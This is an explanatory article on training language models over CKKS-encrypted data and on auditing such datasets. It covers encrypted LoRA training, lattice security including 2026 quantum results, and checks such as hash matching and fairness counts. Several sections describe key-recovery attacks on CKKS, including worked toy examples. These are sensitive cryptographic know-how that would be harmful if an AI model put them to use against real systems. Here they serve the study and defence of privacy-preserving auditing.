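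Felid trains on 16 texts at a time, which fill 48 ciphertexts. It places matching numbers from all 16 texts side by side, so each ciphertext contains a little of every text. This avoids a great many rotations but makes one person's record harder to erase. Deleting a ciphertext would also delete parts of the other 15 texts, so the developer would have to blank out the record's slots in all 48 ciphertexts or ask the client for a new upload.

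### Small trainable matrices

Each layer of the model multiplies its input X by large matrices of weights. Multiplying two ciphertexts costs much more than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number, and weights become ciphertexts as soon as training changes them. Rho and colleagues therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then computes

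X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B.

W stays readable and has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. A has two columns and B has two rows, so together they hold only 3,072 numbers. The server multiplies X by A first and the result by B, because computing AB first would produce an encrypted matrix as large as W. Developers ordinarily use LoRA mainly to save memory. Here it also means that most multiplications pair encrypted data with readable weights, and it reduces the number of ciphertexts needed for trainable weights from 368 to 15.

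### Replacing softmax and other functions

In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models, a mechanism called attention decides how much each token should influence the others. The model computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for every token and scores how well each query matches each key. (These keys have nothing to do with encryption.) The softmax function then turns a token's scores x1, x2, … into weights that add up to one:

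softmax(xi) = exp(xi − α) / Σj exp(xj − α), where α is the largest score.

None of its three main ingredients, the exponential, the division and the search for the largest score, is a polynomial. Rho and colleagues replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between the query Qi and the key Kj:

exp(−‖Qi − Kj‖² / (2√n)),

where n is the length of the vectors. This requires no division by an encrypted number and no search for a maximum. The exponent is never positive, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The server can approximate the exponential as

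exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k),

which takes k squarings. For x = −1 and k = 10, the formula gives 0.3677, and the true value is 0.3679. But ten squarings in a row take ten levels, one more than Rho and colleagues have between bootstraps.

To compute the distances, Felid subtracts all the keys from all the queries at once, which compares each token with itself. It then rotates the keys by one place and subtracts again, which compares each token with its neighbour, and repeats this until it has compared every pair. This takes three levels instead of the earlier system's seven. Felid also uses functional bootstrapping, which applies a function such as the exponential to a number while refreshing it. These changes and others cut the bootstraps for a batch of 16 texts from 2,300 to 919, but one batch still takes nearly 11 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

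The table below lists the main substitutions. ReLU, GELU and tanh are activation functions, which let a network learn more than straight-line relationships. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network similar in size.

| Part of the model | What makes it difficult | Rho and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax in attention | Exponential, division, maximum | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian kernel, or a simpler one based on ReLU |
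| Activation functions | ReLU branches on the sign; GELU and tanh are not polynomials | Polynomial approximation | Functional bootstrapping |
| Layer normalisation | Division by a square root | Polynomial approximation, then Newton's method | Goldschmidt division and Newton's method |
| Weight update | Square root and division | One combined inverse square root | Follows Rho and colleagues' procedure |

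Newton's method improves a rough guess using only operations the server can perform. To find 1/√x, the server starts with a guess y and replaces it with y(3 − xy²)/2. For x = 4, a guess of 0.6 becomes 0.468 and then 0.497, close to the true value of 0.5.

### The gradient and the update

After the forward pass, the server computes how far the predictions were from the labels and works backwards through the layers. Let G be the encrypted gradient that arrives at a layer's output. The gradients for the two small matrices are

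for B: (XA)ᵀG

for A: Xᵀ(GBᵀ),

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. These are again multiplications of ciphertexts. The frozen matrix W needs no gradient of its own and no update.

Rho and colleagues update the weights with a modified version of AdamW, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradients and another, v, of their squares. It divides the first average by √v + ε, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Approximating a square root and then a division is difficult, and 1/x is especially hard to approximate when x can be almost zero. Rho and colleagues instead divide by √(v + ε), which needs only one approximation, and choose a larger ε to keep v + ε further from zero.

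### How well the encrypted models learn

Rho and colleagues tested their model on six tasks from GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests. The original design with softmax and full training averaged 0.707 without encryption. Switching to LoRA and the Gaussian kernel lowered the average to 0.677, and training under encryption lowered it to 0.662. The redesign lowered the average about twice as much as encryption did. The unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs, so part of the drop from encryption may be luck. The score fell much more than the average, from 0.27 to 0.16, on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

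In Zhang and colleagues' tests on three of those tasks, encryption lowered the Gaussian kernel's average from 0.750 to 0.746 and the ReLU-based kernel's from 0.755 to 0.736. Encryption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly at this scale, but results from two-layer models are weak evidence about a modern language model, where errors could build up over many more layers.

The server can handle a larger model if the client stays online and helps. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) have the data owner direct the training while remote machines do most of the computation on encrypted data. They demonstrated the method on a version of Meta's open model Llama with about a billion weights. This arrangement gives the data owner even more control over what happens to the data.

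### What keeps the data secret

The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called Ring Learning With Errors, or Ring-LWE. An attacker receives many pairs of polynomials (a, a·s + e), where the secret s is always the same and each pair has a new random a and a new small error e. The attacker must find s, or merely tell the pairs from random ones. Without the errors, anyone could use school algebra to solve for s from a and a·s. The errors make each equation slightly wrong, and no known method solves the problem efficiently when the polynomials are long enough.

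A CKKS ciphertext is one of these pairs with a message added. If nobody can tell the pairs from random polynomials, the ciphertext also looks random and reveals nothing about the message. Nobody has proved that Ring-LWE is hard, so designers choose N and q by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* gives such values for CKKS, BFV, BGV and other schemes, all of which rely on some form of Learning With Errors.

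Training needs many levels, which require a large q. A larger q makes the problem easier to solve, so designers compensate by increasing N, the length of the polynomials. Zhang and colleagues aim for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack should take about 2^128 operations.

These estimates can change. Köstler and Guimarães found that earlier work on bootstrapping had underestimated the computation needed for one class of attacks by a factor of at least 2^25, so those systems were safer than their designers thought. The biggest recent news about Ring-LWE suggests that it may be less secure than previously thought.

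### The lattice results of November 2026

Ring-LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than anyone had expected. It works on lattices with the kind of algebraic structure that Ring-LWE has. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that such problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the attack is impractical.

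*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), finds that the new attack on two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Some CIRG members received the results two weeks before publication.

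For lattices of a fixed rank (roughly, the number of polynomials involved), CIRG gives a running time of n^O(log n), where n is the ring degree, written N above. Doubling n would square the number of operations for an attack that takes 2^n, but multiplies it by only 2n² for one that takes n^(log₂ n). The formula leaves out constants that are evidently enormous, so it doesn't give the actual running time at any particular size. But it does mean that longer polynomials add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

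The attack slows down sharply as the rank grows. This partly shields ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which keep the ring degree n at 256 and raise the rank to reach higher security levels. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce this slowdown. CKKS keeps the rank low and makes n large. Felid's ring degree is 256 times that of ML-KEM, so the attack's advantage over older methods should be greater there.

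This does not mean the attack can break CKKS. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and CKKS differs from the standards in more than ring degree. CIRG and Ryan discuss only the standards, and no published estimate appears to cover rings as large as those in CKKS. Without one, we cannot say from these results how much of its security margin CKKS has lost, if any.

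CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These take slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, sees no threat to systems in use today but advises choosing sizes that can withstand AI-assisted attacks (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). For CKKS, following that advice usually means raising N, which slows training and helps less against the new algorithm than against older ones.

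### Data that stays on the server for years

An encrypted dataset has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. *A quick post on Chen's algorithm*, about an earlier quantum algorithm for lattices, warns that future quantum computers could break messages encrypted today. An attacker could copy the ciphertexts now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Many business messages would be worthless after 20 years, but a medical record or a genome can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

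The data owner can't fully undo this exposure. It can re-encrypt the records under a stronger scheme and ask the developer to delete the old ciphertexts, but it can't recall copies somebody has already taken. A practical attack could also change the developer's legal position, because an old archive might become personal data once the developer had a reasonable means of reading it.

The safest course is to delete the ciphertexts when training ends. But European authorities can demand access to the training data of high-risk systems, and questions about a model may come up years after training. A developer that has deleted its ciphertexts would have to rely on the data owner to have kept the records and to hand over the same ones used in training.

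## The view that encryption and auditing exclude each other

On one view, a developer must choose between training on encrypted data and knowing what the data contain. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) write in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that auditability "may seem to be in direct conflict" with private machine learning, but they think secure computation can in principle provide both.

The best case for the view draws on results that weren't about dataset audits. A developer learns nothing from ciphertexts alone, so it has to ask the key holder to decrypt something. The key holder may not be able to tell what it is decrypting, and even an honest answer can give away the secret key.

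### Why the developer can learn nothing alone

Cryptographers use a game to define what it means for a ciphertext to reveal nothing. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, give the version for homomorphic encryption:

1. The key holder generates the keys. It gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation keys, which a server needs for operations such as multiplication and bootstrapping.
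2. The attacker picks two messages of the same length.
3. The key holder tosses a coin, encrypts one of the messages, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time. A scheme has indistinguishability under chosen plaintext attack (IND-CPA) if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. Formally, for messages x0 and x1, the attacker's advantage

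|Pr[attacker answers "x1" when given x0] − Pr[attacker answers "x1" when given x1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the keys get longer.

Suppose a developer had a program that could tell from a ciphertext, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the record inside was on a list of banned images. The developer could play the IND-CPA game with one banned image and one harmless image, and use the program to tell which had been encrypted. The developer would be right 90 per cent of the time, but a scheme is IND-CPA secure only if no player can do better than 50 per cent. So if CKKS is IND-CPA secure, no such program exists, even one with only 51 per cent accuracy.

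The argument also covers statistics, such as the share of women in a dataset. If a program could tell an encrypted dataset with few women from one with many, its response would have to change as records were replaced one at a time to turn the first dataset into the second. Each replacement is a game about a single record. With a million records, at least one replacement would account for a millionth or more of the total difference, which is still far more than a secure scheme permits.

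Computing on the ciphertexts first doesn't help. The attacker in the game has the evaluation keys, so it can run any homomorphic check, including a comparison with a banned list. But the output is encrypted, and a developer that could read it would win the game. Kanpak and colleagues write that a server computing on ciphertexts "cannot inspect, compare, or branch on a value". Their own server does run comparisons under encryption, but it never learns the results.

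IND-CPA protects only the content of messages. A developer still sees who sent each upload and how large it was, and in Kanpak and colleagues' system the number of records each client holds is public. The guarantee also depends on two assumptions: that Ring-LWE is hard, and that it is safe to publish the encrypted secret key used in bootstrapping. Kanpak and colleagues call the second assumption standard for CKKS, but it doesn't follow from the first.

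### Why the key holder may not know what it is decrypting

Every audit of the contents therefore needs the key holder's help. Suppose several hospitals have split the key, and the developer sends them an encrypted verdict to decrypt. Each hospital has to decide whether to take part. Kanpak and colleagues prove that its decision can't depend on what is inside the ciphertext. Let D be any efficient procedure the hospital uses to decide, with 1 meaning that it helps. Their Proposition 1 states that for any two messages m0 and m1,

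|Pr[D(Enc(m0)) = 1] − Pr[D(Enc(m1)) = 1]| is negligible,

as long as nothing else the hospital knows depends on the message.

The proof reuses the IND-CPA game. A hospital can't decrypt with only its one share of the key, so if it could tell a proper request from an improper one, it could win the game. A hospital that reliably helps decrypt genuine verdicts will therefore help just as reliably when a dishonest server submits a patient's record instead.

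A verdict may be a single number, but its ciphertext has slots for thousands. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, the server is supposed to set every slot except the first to zero before it requests decryption, but the clients cannot check that it did. For a task with four classes, the whole shared part of the trained model fits into one ciphertext, so a single unchecked request could leak it.

Kanpak and colleagues describe two ways to avoid trusting the server, neither of which their system uses. A checker could repeat the server's computation on the same ciphertexts and compare the results bit by bit, but it would have to do so for every request and would need copies of all the encrypted inputs. Alternatively, the server could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed computation.

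A sole key holder can check more, because it can decrypt a result and look at it before passing it on. It would notice if the result were a page of patient data instead of a yes or no, but not if the yes or no answered a different question, such as whether a particular patient has cancer.

A dishonest server can also try to steal the secret key. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) gives an example of an attacker recovering an entire BFV key from one decryption request. The idea is easy to see in CKKS, where decryption computes c0 + c1·s. If the server submits the pair (0, 1), the result is the secret key s. The server can disguise the pair by adding an encryption of zero, which makes both parts look random but barely changes the result.

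### How an honest answer can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS works even if everybody follows the protocol. It exploits the noise left in decrypted results, which Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, treated as part of the ordinary error of an approximate calculation. Write m' for the decrypted result before division by the scaling factor. Then

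m' = c0 + c1·s (mod q).

Anyone who has the ciphertext and sees the result knows everything in this equation except s. If c1 has an inverse modulo q, they can solve for the key directly:

s = (m' − c0)·c1⁻¹ (mod q).

The earlier CKKS example had a modulus q of 100,000,000, a scaling factor of 1000 and the ciphertext (80,090,020, 31,415,926), which decrypted to 1.502. A server that learns this result multiplies it by 1000 to get 1502, then subtracts 80,090,020, which leaves 19,911,482 modulo q. It then looks for a key s for which 31,415,926 × s leaves the same remainder. Only two numbers below q qualify, 7 and 50,000,007. Real keys are made of small numbers, so the server picks 7, which is the correct key.

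If the key holder had announced 1.5 instead, the server would have looked for a remainder of 19,911,480. The solutions, 26,104,980 and 76,104,980, are useless. An unknown error of just 2 makes the algebra fail, in the same way that small errors make Ring-LWE hard.

An exact scheme removes the noise before it releases an answer. An attacker who knows the inputs and the computation could work out that answer alone, so IND-CPA doesn't need to cover decrypted results. For approximate schemes, Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter game called IND-CPA-D. In this game, the attacker may also choose computations and see their decrypted results, unless the correct result would reveal which message the key holder had encrypted. CKKS is secure under IND-CPA but not under IND-CPA-D.

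Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source CKKS libraries. In one experiment, they computed the variance of 32,768 random numbers under encryption and decrypted the result. They ran each setting 100 times, and in most settings the attack recovered the key every time. A run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly for ordinary key generation and encrypted computation. The failures occurred with very large numbers, for which decoding introduced extra rounding errors, but they consider those settings insecure too.

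An auditor might request a variance. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that upload encrypted records to a cloud service, which answers an investigator's statistical queries. A single answer could reveal the key and expose every hospital's records. However, the attack as tested used the decrypted contents of every slot. A key holder that released only one rounded figure would presumably reveal much less.

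### Adding noise and what it costs

The usual repair is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds fresh random noise to a result before releasing it. The noise hides the exact value of m', so the attacker's equation contains an unknown error again. Li, Micciancio and colleagues prove in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* that enough of this noise makes CKKS secure under IND-CPA-D, and that much less would not be enough.

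The noise reduces precision. Li and colleagues put the typical amount at about 75 bits, which blurs roughly the last 23 decimal digits of the scaled result. They also propose a less strict security standard that needs about 45 bits, or 14 digits. To keep the answer readable, the parties have to use a larger scaling factor and modulus, which slows the whole computation.

Kanpak and colleagues use a scaling factor of 2^45, and the noise required by the standard rule would have erased the answer. The version they tested adds far less noise, so their security proof doesn't cover it, and they say it is an open question whether an attacker could exploit the missing noise. They recommend noise of about 2^25, which is still less than the rule requires but leaves 20 bits of precision. With that amount, all 150 decryptions they tried returned the right label.

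Twenty bits of precision is accurate to about one part in a million, which is plenty for an audit verdict and for most statistics about who is in a dataset. The loss of precision therefore matters less for audits than for work that needs many accurate digits.

Choosing the right amount of noise is harder. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from systems whose designers had based the noise on average errors rather than the worst case (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that noise flooding can also fail if the parties choose their settings for one computation and then run a different one.

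According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, the flooding mode in OpenFHE, a widely used library, requires a fresh key pair for each planned type of computation. A developer with an old encrypted dataset might therefore have to ask the data owner to encrypt it again before running a new check. This is awkward for audits, because many follow an incident that nobody foresaw. Lycklama and colleagues regard such audits as essential, since developers can't predict everything that might go wrong with a model.

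In January 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) and Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024) showed that exact schemes, which had seemed to avoid the problem, can be vulnerable too. An exact scheme rounds the noise away, but if the noise has grown too large, the rounding gives a wrong answer, and an attacker can learn something about the noise from the error. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) explains that the weakness appears when wrong decryptions are more than negligibly likely. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) note that designers can prevent the known attacks by making bootstrapping failures rare enough. An exact scheme with careful settings is therefore still an option for audits.

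### What repeated questions reveal

In Kanpak and colleagues' system, a client that repeats an identical query gets an answer based on the same ciphertext but with fresh noise. If the client and the server work together, they can average many such answers until the noise is small enough to round off, then solve for the key as before. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that this would take about 500,000 repetitions with the settings they tested, and conclude that a real deployment must reject duplicate queries.

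As another defence, Li and Micciancio had suggested deriving the noise from the ciphertext so that repeated decryptions return the same value. But Guo and colleagues found that this gave no additional protection against their attacks.

Even perfectly secure encryption can't stop correct answers to an auditor's queries from revealing information about the records. If an auditor learns that 412 patients in a dataset have diabetes, then repeats the count without one patient's record and gets 411, the auditor knows that this patient has diabetes.

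Totals carry a similar risk when several owners pool their data. Kanpak and colleagues point out that if all the owners but one combined their own figures and subtracted them from the overall total for each class, they would learn the remaining owner's figures. Their system therefore never decrypts these totals. But an auditor needs such totals to check whether the pooled data are representative.

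Answers from a trained model can be much less revealing. Kanpak and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the shared part of their model in readable form and had it guess which records were in the training data. The attacker scored between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But this is weak evidence about dataset audits, because the shared part is a very simple model and a dataset check is meant to reveal something about the records.

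### Releasing only one bit

An obvious defense against these attacks is to release only a yes or no. A one-bit verdict contains no visible noise, so an attacker can't set up Li and Micciancio's equation. It also reveals less about the records than a detailed statistic.

But a dishonest developer can recover the key from one-bit answers if it gets enough of them, as Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) show in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*. Suppose the key holder decrypts whatever the server sends and reports an error if the result is outside the expected range. The server takes a valid ciphertext, adds a large number t to c1, and subtracts u·t from c0, where u is its guess at the key. The altered ciphertext decrypts to

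m' + t·(s − u).

If the guess is right, the extra term vanishes and the key holder accepts the result; otherwise, the result is far out of range and the key holder reports an error.

Guessing a whole key this way would be impractical, because a typical key has N coefficients that can each be −1, 0 or 1, giving 3^N possibilities. Bian and colleagues instead test one coefficient at a time, using the rotation keys that the server commonly has for bootstrapping, and need at most 2N answers. With N at 65,536, they recovered the key after about 109,000 answers, in under two and a half hours. Some systems use keys that are mostly zeros to save computation, and one such key of the same length took about 1,800 answers. The server randomises every query, so the key holder can't spot the attack by looking for near-duplicates.

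A verdict of "match" or "no match" could give the developer the same kind of signal. If the key holder reported a verdict on each of a million records, the developer would get more than nine times as many answers as the attack needs against a typical key. A single verdict on the whole dataset would provide only one answer, so one-bit verdicts are much safer for questions about a whole dataset than for a search through individual records.

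The attack works only if the developer sees the answers and the key holder decrypts ciphertexts without checking where they came from. Sending the answers only to an independent auditor would help, as long as the developer couldn't infer them from what happened next. Repeating the server's computation, as Kanpak and colleagues suggest, would expose the altered ciphertexts.

### Limiting the number of questions

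The key holder can also cap the number of decryptions, which makes noise flooding easier to plan. Kanpak and colleagues report that the noise needs only half a bit more each time the number of permitted decryptions doubles, so allowing a million decryptions instead of one requires about ten extra bits. Once the parties reach the cap, they have to switch to a new key.

A cap doesn't limit what a single request can contain, so it doesn't stop a server from submitting a patient's record in place of a verdict. It can also end an audit too early, because an investigator who finds one suspicious record will want to ask more questions, possibly about thousands of others. If continuing requires a new key and the data owner re-encrypts the dataset, the investigator also needs some assurance that the records haven't changed.

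### Splitting the key

An independent auditor could hold one share of a key split among several parties, but Proposition 1 is about this arrangement. Adding more hospitals to the quorum doesn't help if none of them can see what they are decrypting. The hospitals also need to add noise, because multiparty CKKS without it fails under IND-CPA-D, as Kanpak and colleagues note.

The parties also have to generate the key carefully. Kanpak and colleagues warn that if each party just publishes its contribution to the public key, the last one can choose a contribution that cancels out the others. That party would then hold the whole secret key and could read everything encrypted with the public key. The others would notice only when a joint decryption failed. The parties can prevent this by all committing to their contributions before anyone reveals one.

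Work on secure multiparty computation suggests that a dishonest participant could also falsify the verdict. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) studied protocols designed for honest-but-curious participants. In most of them, a participant can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication without seeing the numbers involved. It can easily flip the outcome of a comparison, because the outcome is a single bit, and with a little more work it can force the outcome it wants. In an audit, this could turn "match" into "no match". Jagielski and colleagues found almost no risk of the other participants detecting such cheating during training.

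Some protocols can catch this kind of cheating, but they need more computing resources. Even with them, a participant can block an audit by refusing to cooperate. Lycklama and colleagues therefore require that the other participants be able to identify whoever aborts an audit, since a dishonest participant could otherwise do so without consequences.

### How much the argument proves

The first part of the argument is close to conclusive. As long as the encryption is secure, a developer without the key can't learn anything about the contents of its training data, even with better algorithms or faster computers.

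But IND-CPA restricts only those who can't decrypt, so it doesn't prevent a key holder from decrypting a verdict and passing it on. The other attacks show what can go wrong when a key holder does this. Each depends on a condition the parties can address, such as too little noise, too many answers, or a server whose work nobody checks, so the attacks don't make a secure audit impossible. It is still difficult, because some of the remedies take substantial resources and Kanpak and colleagues' own system lacks several of them.

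Kanpak and colleagues also provide a small working example of an encrypted check. Their clients have to choose between two versions of a model, and each client holds private test records. The server scores both versions under encryption, and the clients jointly decrypt only which one did better. The decrypted answer was correct in all twelve configurations they tested. This was a test of models rather than an audit of data, and it assumed an honest server, but it produced a useful fact about private records without anyone having to reveal them.

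The claim that encryption and auditing exclude each other is therefore too strong. The argument does establish that a developer can't audit encrypted data without the key holder, who is often the data owner and so has the most to hide.

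## The view that checks can run on the encrypted data

The developer can check an encrypted dataset without seeing any of it if the key holder is willing to decrypt the result. On this view, auditing encrypted data mostly means rewriting each check as additions and multiplications. Some checks are easy to rewrite, including searching for known files and counting the people in each group.

### Searching for known files

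A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint called a hash. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so companies can search for the images without holding copies.

Suppose the data owner encrypts the hash h of a record, and the developer has a list of banned hashes b1, b2, …, bn. The server picks a random number r, which must not be zero, and computes

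r · (h − b1)(h − b2) … (h − bn).

If h is on the list, one of the factors is zero, so the result is zero. Otherwise the result is a random number that reveals nothing about the list.

Chen, Laine and Rindal use this formula in *Fast Private Set Intersection from Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), with an exact scheme whose arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime. If the prime is 101 and the banned hashes are 12, 40 and 77, a record with hash 40 gives 28 × 0 × (−37) = 0. A record with hash 41 gives 29 × 1 × (−36) = −1044, which leaves a remainder of 67, and multiplying by r = 5 changes that to 32. The modulus has to be prime because otherwise two nonzero factors could multiply to zero and look like a match, as 4 × 25 would with a modulus of 100.

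CKKS is poorly suited to this check because its small errors make zero hard to distinguish from almost zero. *Encrypted Federated Search Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) therefore uses BFV to match names and ID numbers exactly, and CKKS only for similarity scores. A data owner who encrypts records under CKKS for training would have to encrypt the records' hashes separately under an exact scheme.

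The formula is one method of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their sets share without revealing the rest. The naive computation takes a multiplication for every pair of items, but Chen and colleagues found many shortcuts. They compared 5,000 items with a list of 16 million in 36 seconds, after 71 seconds of preparation. Their items were only 32 bits long, and an audit would need longer hashes. A list of 16 million covers about one in 270 of all 32-bit values, so a million harmless files would produce roughly 3,700 accidental matches.

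In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the party that encrypts its items also decrypts the answers. A data owner in that role would learn which of its records are on the list, and could delete them or report that there were none. The auditor could take that role by encrypting the banned list under its own key and having the data owner compute the formula. But a dishonest owner could then send back encryptions of random numbers, which the auditor would read as "no match". It would be safer to have the developer's server compute the formula and several key holders convert the result so that only the auditor can decrypt it.

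The server can also multiply all the records' results together, which gives zero if any record matches. The auditor then gets one answer for the whole search instead of one for each record. This reveals far less, but the auditor doesn't learn how many records matched or which ones.

### Searching for near-duplicates

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. To catch altered copies, companies use perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same when somebody crops or rotates a picture. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, define the difference between two such hashes as the share of bits that differ. Two images count as similar if this share is below a chosen threshold. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) explains that a lower threshold wrongly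 flags fewer images but misses more altered copies.

The threshold makes the encrypted check much more expensive. PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook, has 256 bits. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) uses a threshold of 0.325 for PDQ, which allows 83 bits to differ. The server can count the differing bits, d, with additions alone, because it can read the banned hash. But to test whether d is at most 83, it has to compute

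d(d − 1)(d − 2) … (d − 83),

which is zero only if d is one of those 84 values. An exact match needs one factor for each entry on the list, while this test needs 84.

Newer protocols avoid most of these comparisons. In *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) first label every item so that any two similar items get the same label. The parties then measure distances only between items that share a label. Their protocol was 9 to 145 times as fast as two earlier protocols from 2024 and 2025.

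The method assumes that each item differs clearly from all the others in its set in at least one coordinate. Binary hashes can't meet that condition once the threshold allows even one differing bit. A training set with several near-copies of one picture would also violate it, even if the hashes used larger numbers. Yang and colleagues' protocol also needs the data owner to take part using readable hashes, so it can't run on ciphertexts the developer already has.

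An earlier system by Kulshrestha and Mayer does work with PDQ, but it took 27.5 seconds to check one image against a list of about a million, according to *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021). At that speed, checking a million images one at a time would take more than ten months.

The best-known attempt to use private matching on a large scale was Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against hashes of known abuse images. The protocol could find only exact matches, so Apple used a perceptual hash, NeuralHash, that usually gave similar images identical values. Apple would be able to see the matching photos only once an account had more than a set number of them.

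Apple dropped the plan after protests from privacy groups. Hawkes and colleagues report that the main worry was the hidden list, since a government could press Apple or its partner organisation to add hashes of other material. A data owner has similar reason to worry about an audit, because it can't tell whether the developer is searching for abuse images or for a competitor's documents.

The data owner could avoid the cryptography by sending its hashes unencrypted, but that may expose the images. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes. The generator could then produce a rough likeness, with recognisable hair and facial features, from a new hash alone. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes instead that hashes protect the content well enough. Even if that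 is right, anyone with an unencrypted hash can test whether it belongs to a known image.

### Running a classifier

A list of hashes can only find files that somebody has already identified. To find new material, the server can run a classifier, a model trained to recognise a category such as spam or violent threats.

In *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Cheon, Kang and colleagues (2026) run a simple text classifier entirely under CKKS. It gives every word a score for each category and adds up the scores. If "free" scores 2 for spam, "prize" scores 3 and "meeting" scores −4, an email with "free" and "prize" scores 5, and adding "meeting" lowers the total to 1.

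The additions are easy, but the server has to look up each word's score without knowing the word. An earlier method used a long encrypted list for each word, with a one in the right position and zeros elsewhere. Cheon and colleagues get the same score from successive powers of a single encrypted number, which are much easier to compute. This cut the time per email from 9.1 seconds to 0.083 seconds when the server processed 256 emails together. At that rate, a million emails would take about 23 hours.

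The classifier correctly labelled 98.87 per cent of emails in a spam test and 90.15 per cent of drug reviews in a test of whether the writer was satisfied. These figures come from running the same model on readable text, and accuracy on encrypted text should be similar as long as the errors in CKKS stay small. The tests provide little evidence about harder categories. A classifier that adds up word scores can recognise spam, but it would probably struggle to tell instructions for making a weapon from a news report about one. Making that distinction requires a larger network, which takes far more computation under encryption.

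A developer that already has encrypted embeddings, as in Zhang and colleagues' Felid, can skip the lookup. It can train a classifier on embeddings of readable text, then run that classifier on the encrypted embeddings it uses to train its model.

In Cheon and colleagues' system, the client decrypts a score for each category and picks the highest. An audit should reveal less than that, so the server would first convert the scores into a flag of 0 or 1. The conversion would use the kind of steep polynomial that becomes unreliable near the threshold.

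### Counting people and outcomes

Statistics about balance and bias are the checks best suited to CKKS, because they need few multiplications and tolerate small errors. Slot-by-slot arithmetic and rotation, the operations Pirillo and Colombo list for CKKS, are enough to compute all of them.

Suppose a bank uploads a million encrypted loan records. For each record i, the number g_i is 1 if the applicant is a woman and 0 if not, and y_i is 1 if the bank approved the loan and 0 if not. The server computes three totals:

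- Σ g_i, the number of women
- Σ y_i, the number of approvals
- Σ g_i·y_i, the number of women approved

If these totals decrypt to 300,000, 440,000 and 90,000, the bank approved 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the other applicants. The auditor does the divisions after decryption, so the server never divides by an encrypted number. The check takes one multiplication per record, and nobody reads an individual application. The auditor should avoid asking about very small groups, since their totals can reveal facts about individuals.

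The server can count records by age or income band in the same way if the data owner supplies a separate column of ones and zeros for each band. The server then doesn't have to compare encrypted values, but the parties have to choose the bands before the upload.

A dishonest owner could enter 500 instead of 1 in a single record to make a group look larger. The server can detect this by computing Σ (g_i(1 − g_i))², which is zero only if every entry is 0 or 1. Under CKKS, the parties would accept a result very close to zero. But this check doesn't show that the entries are true, so an owner that marks men as women would pass.

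### Removing records without knowing which

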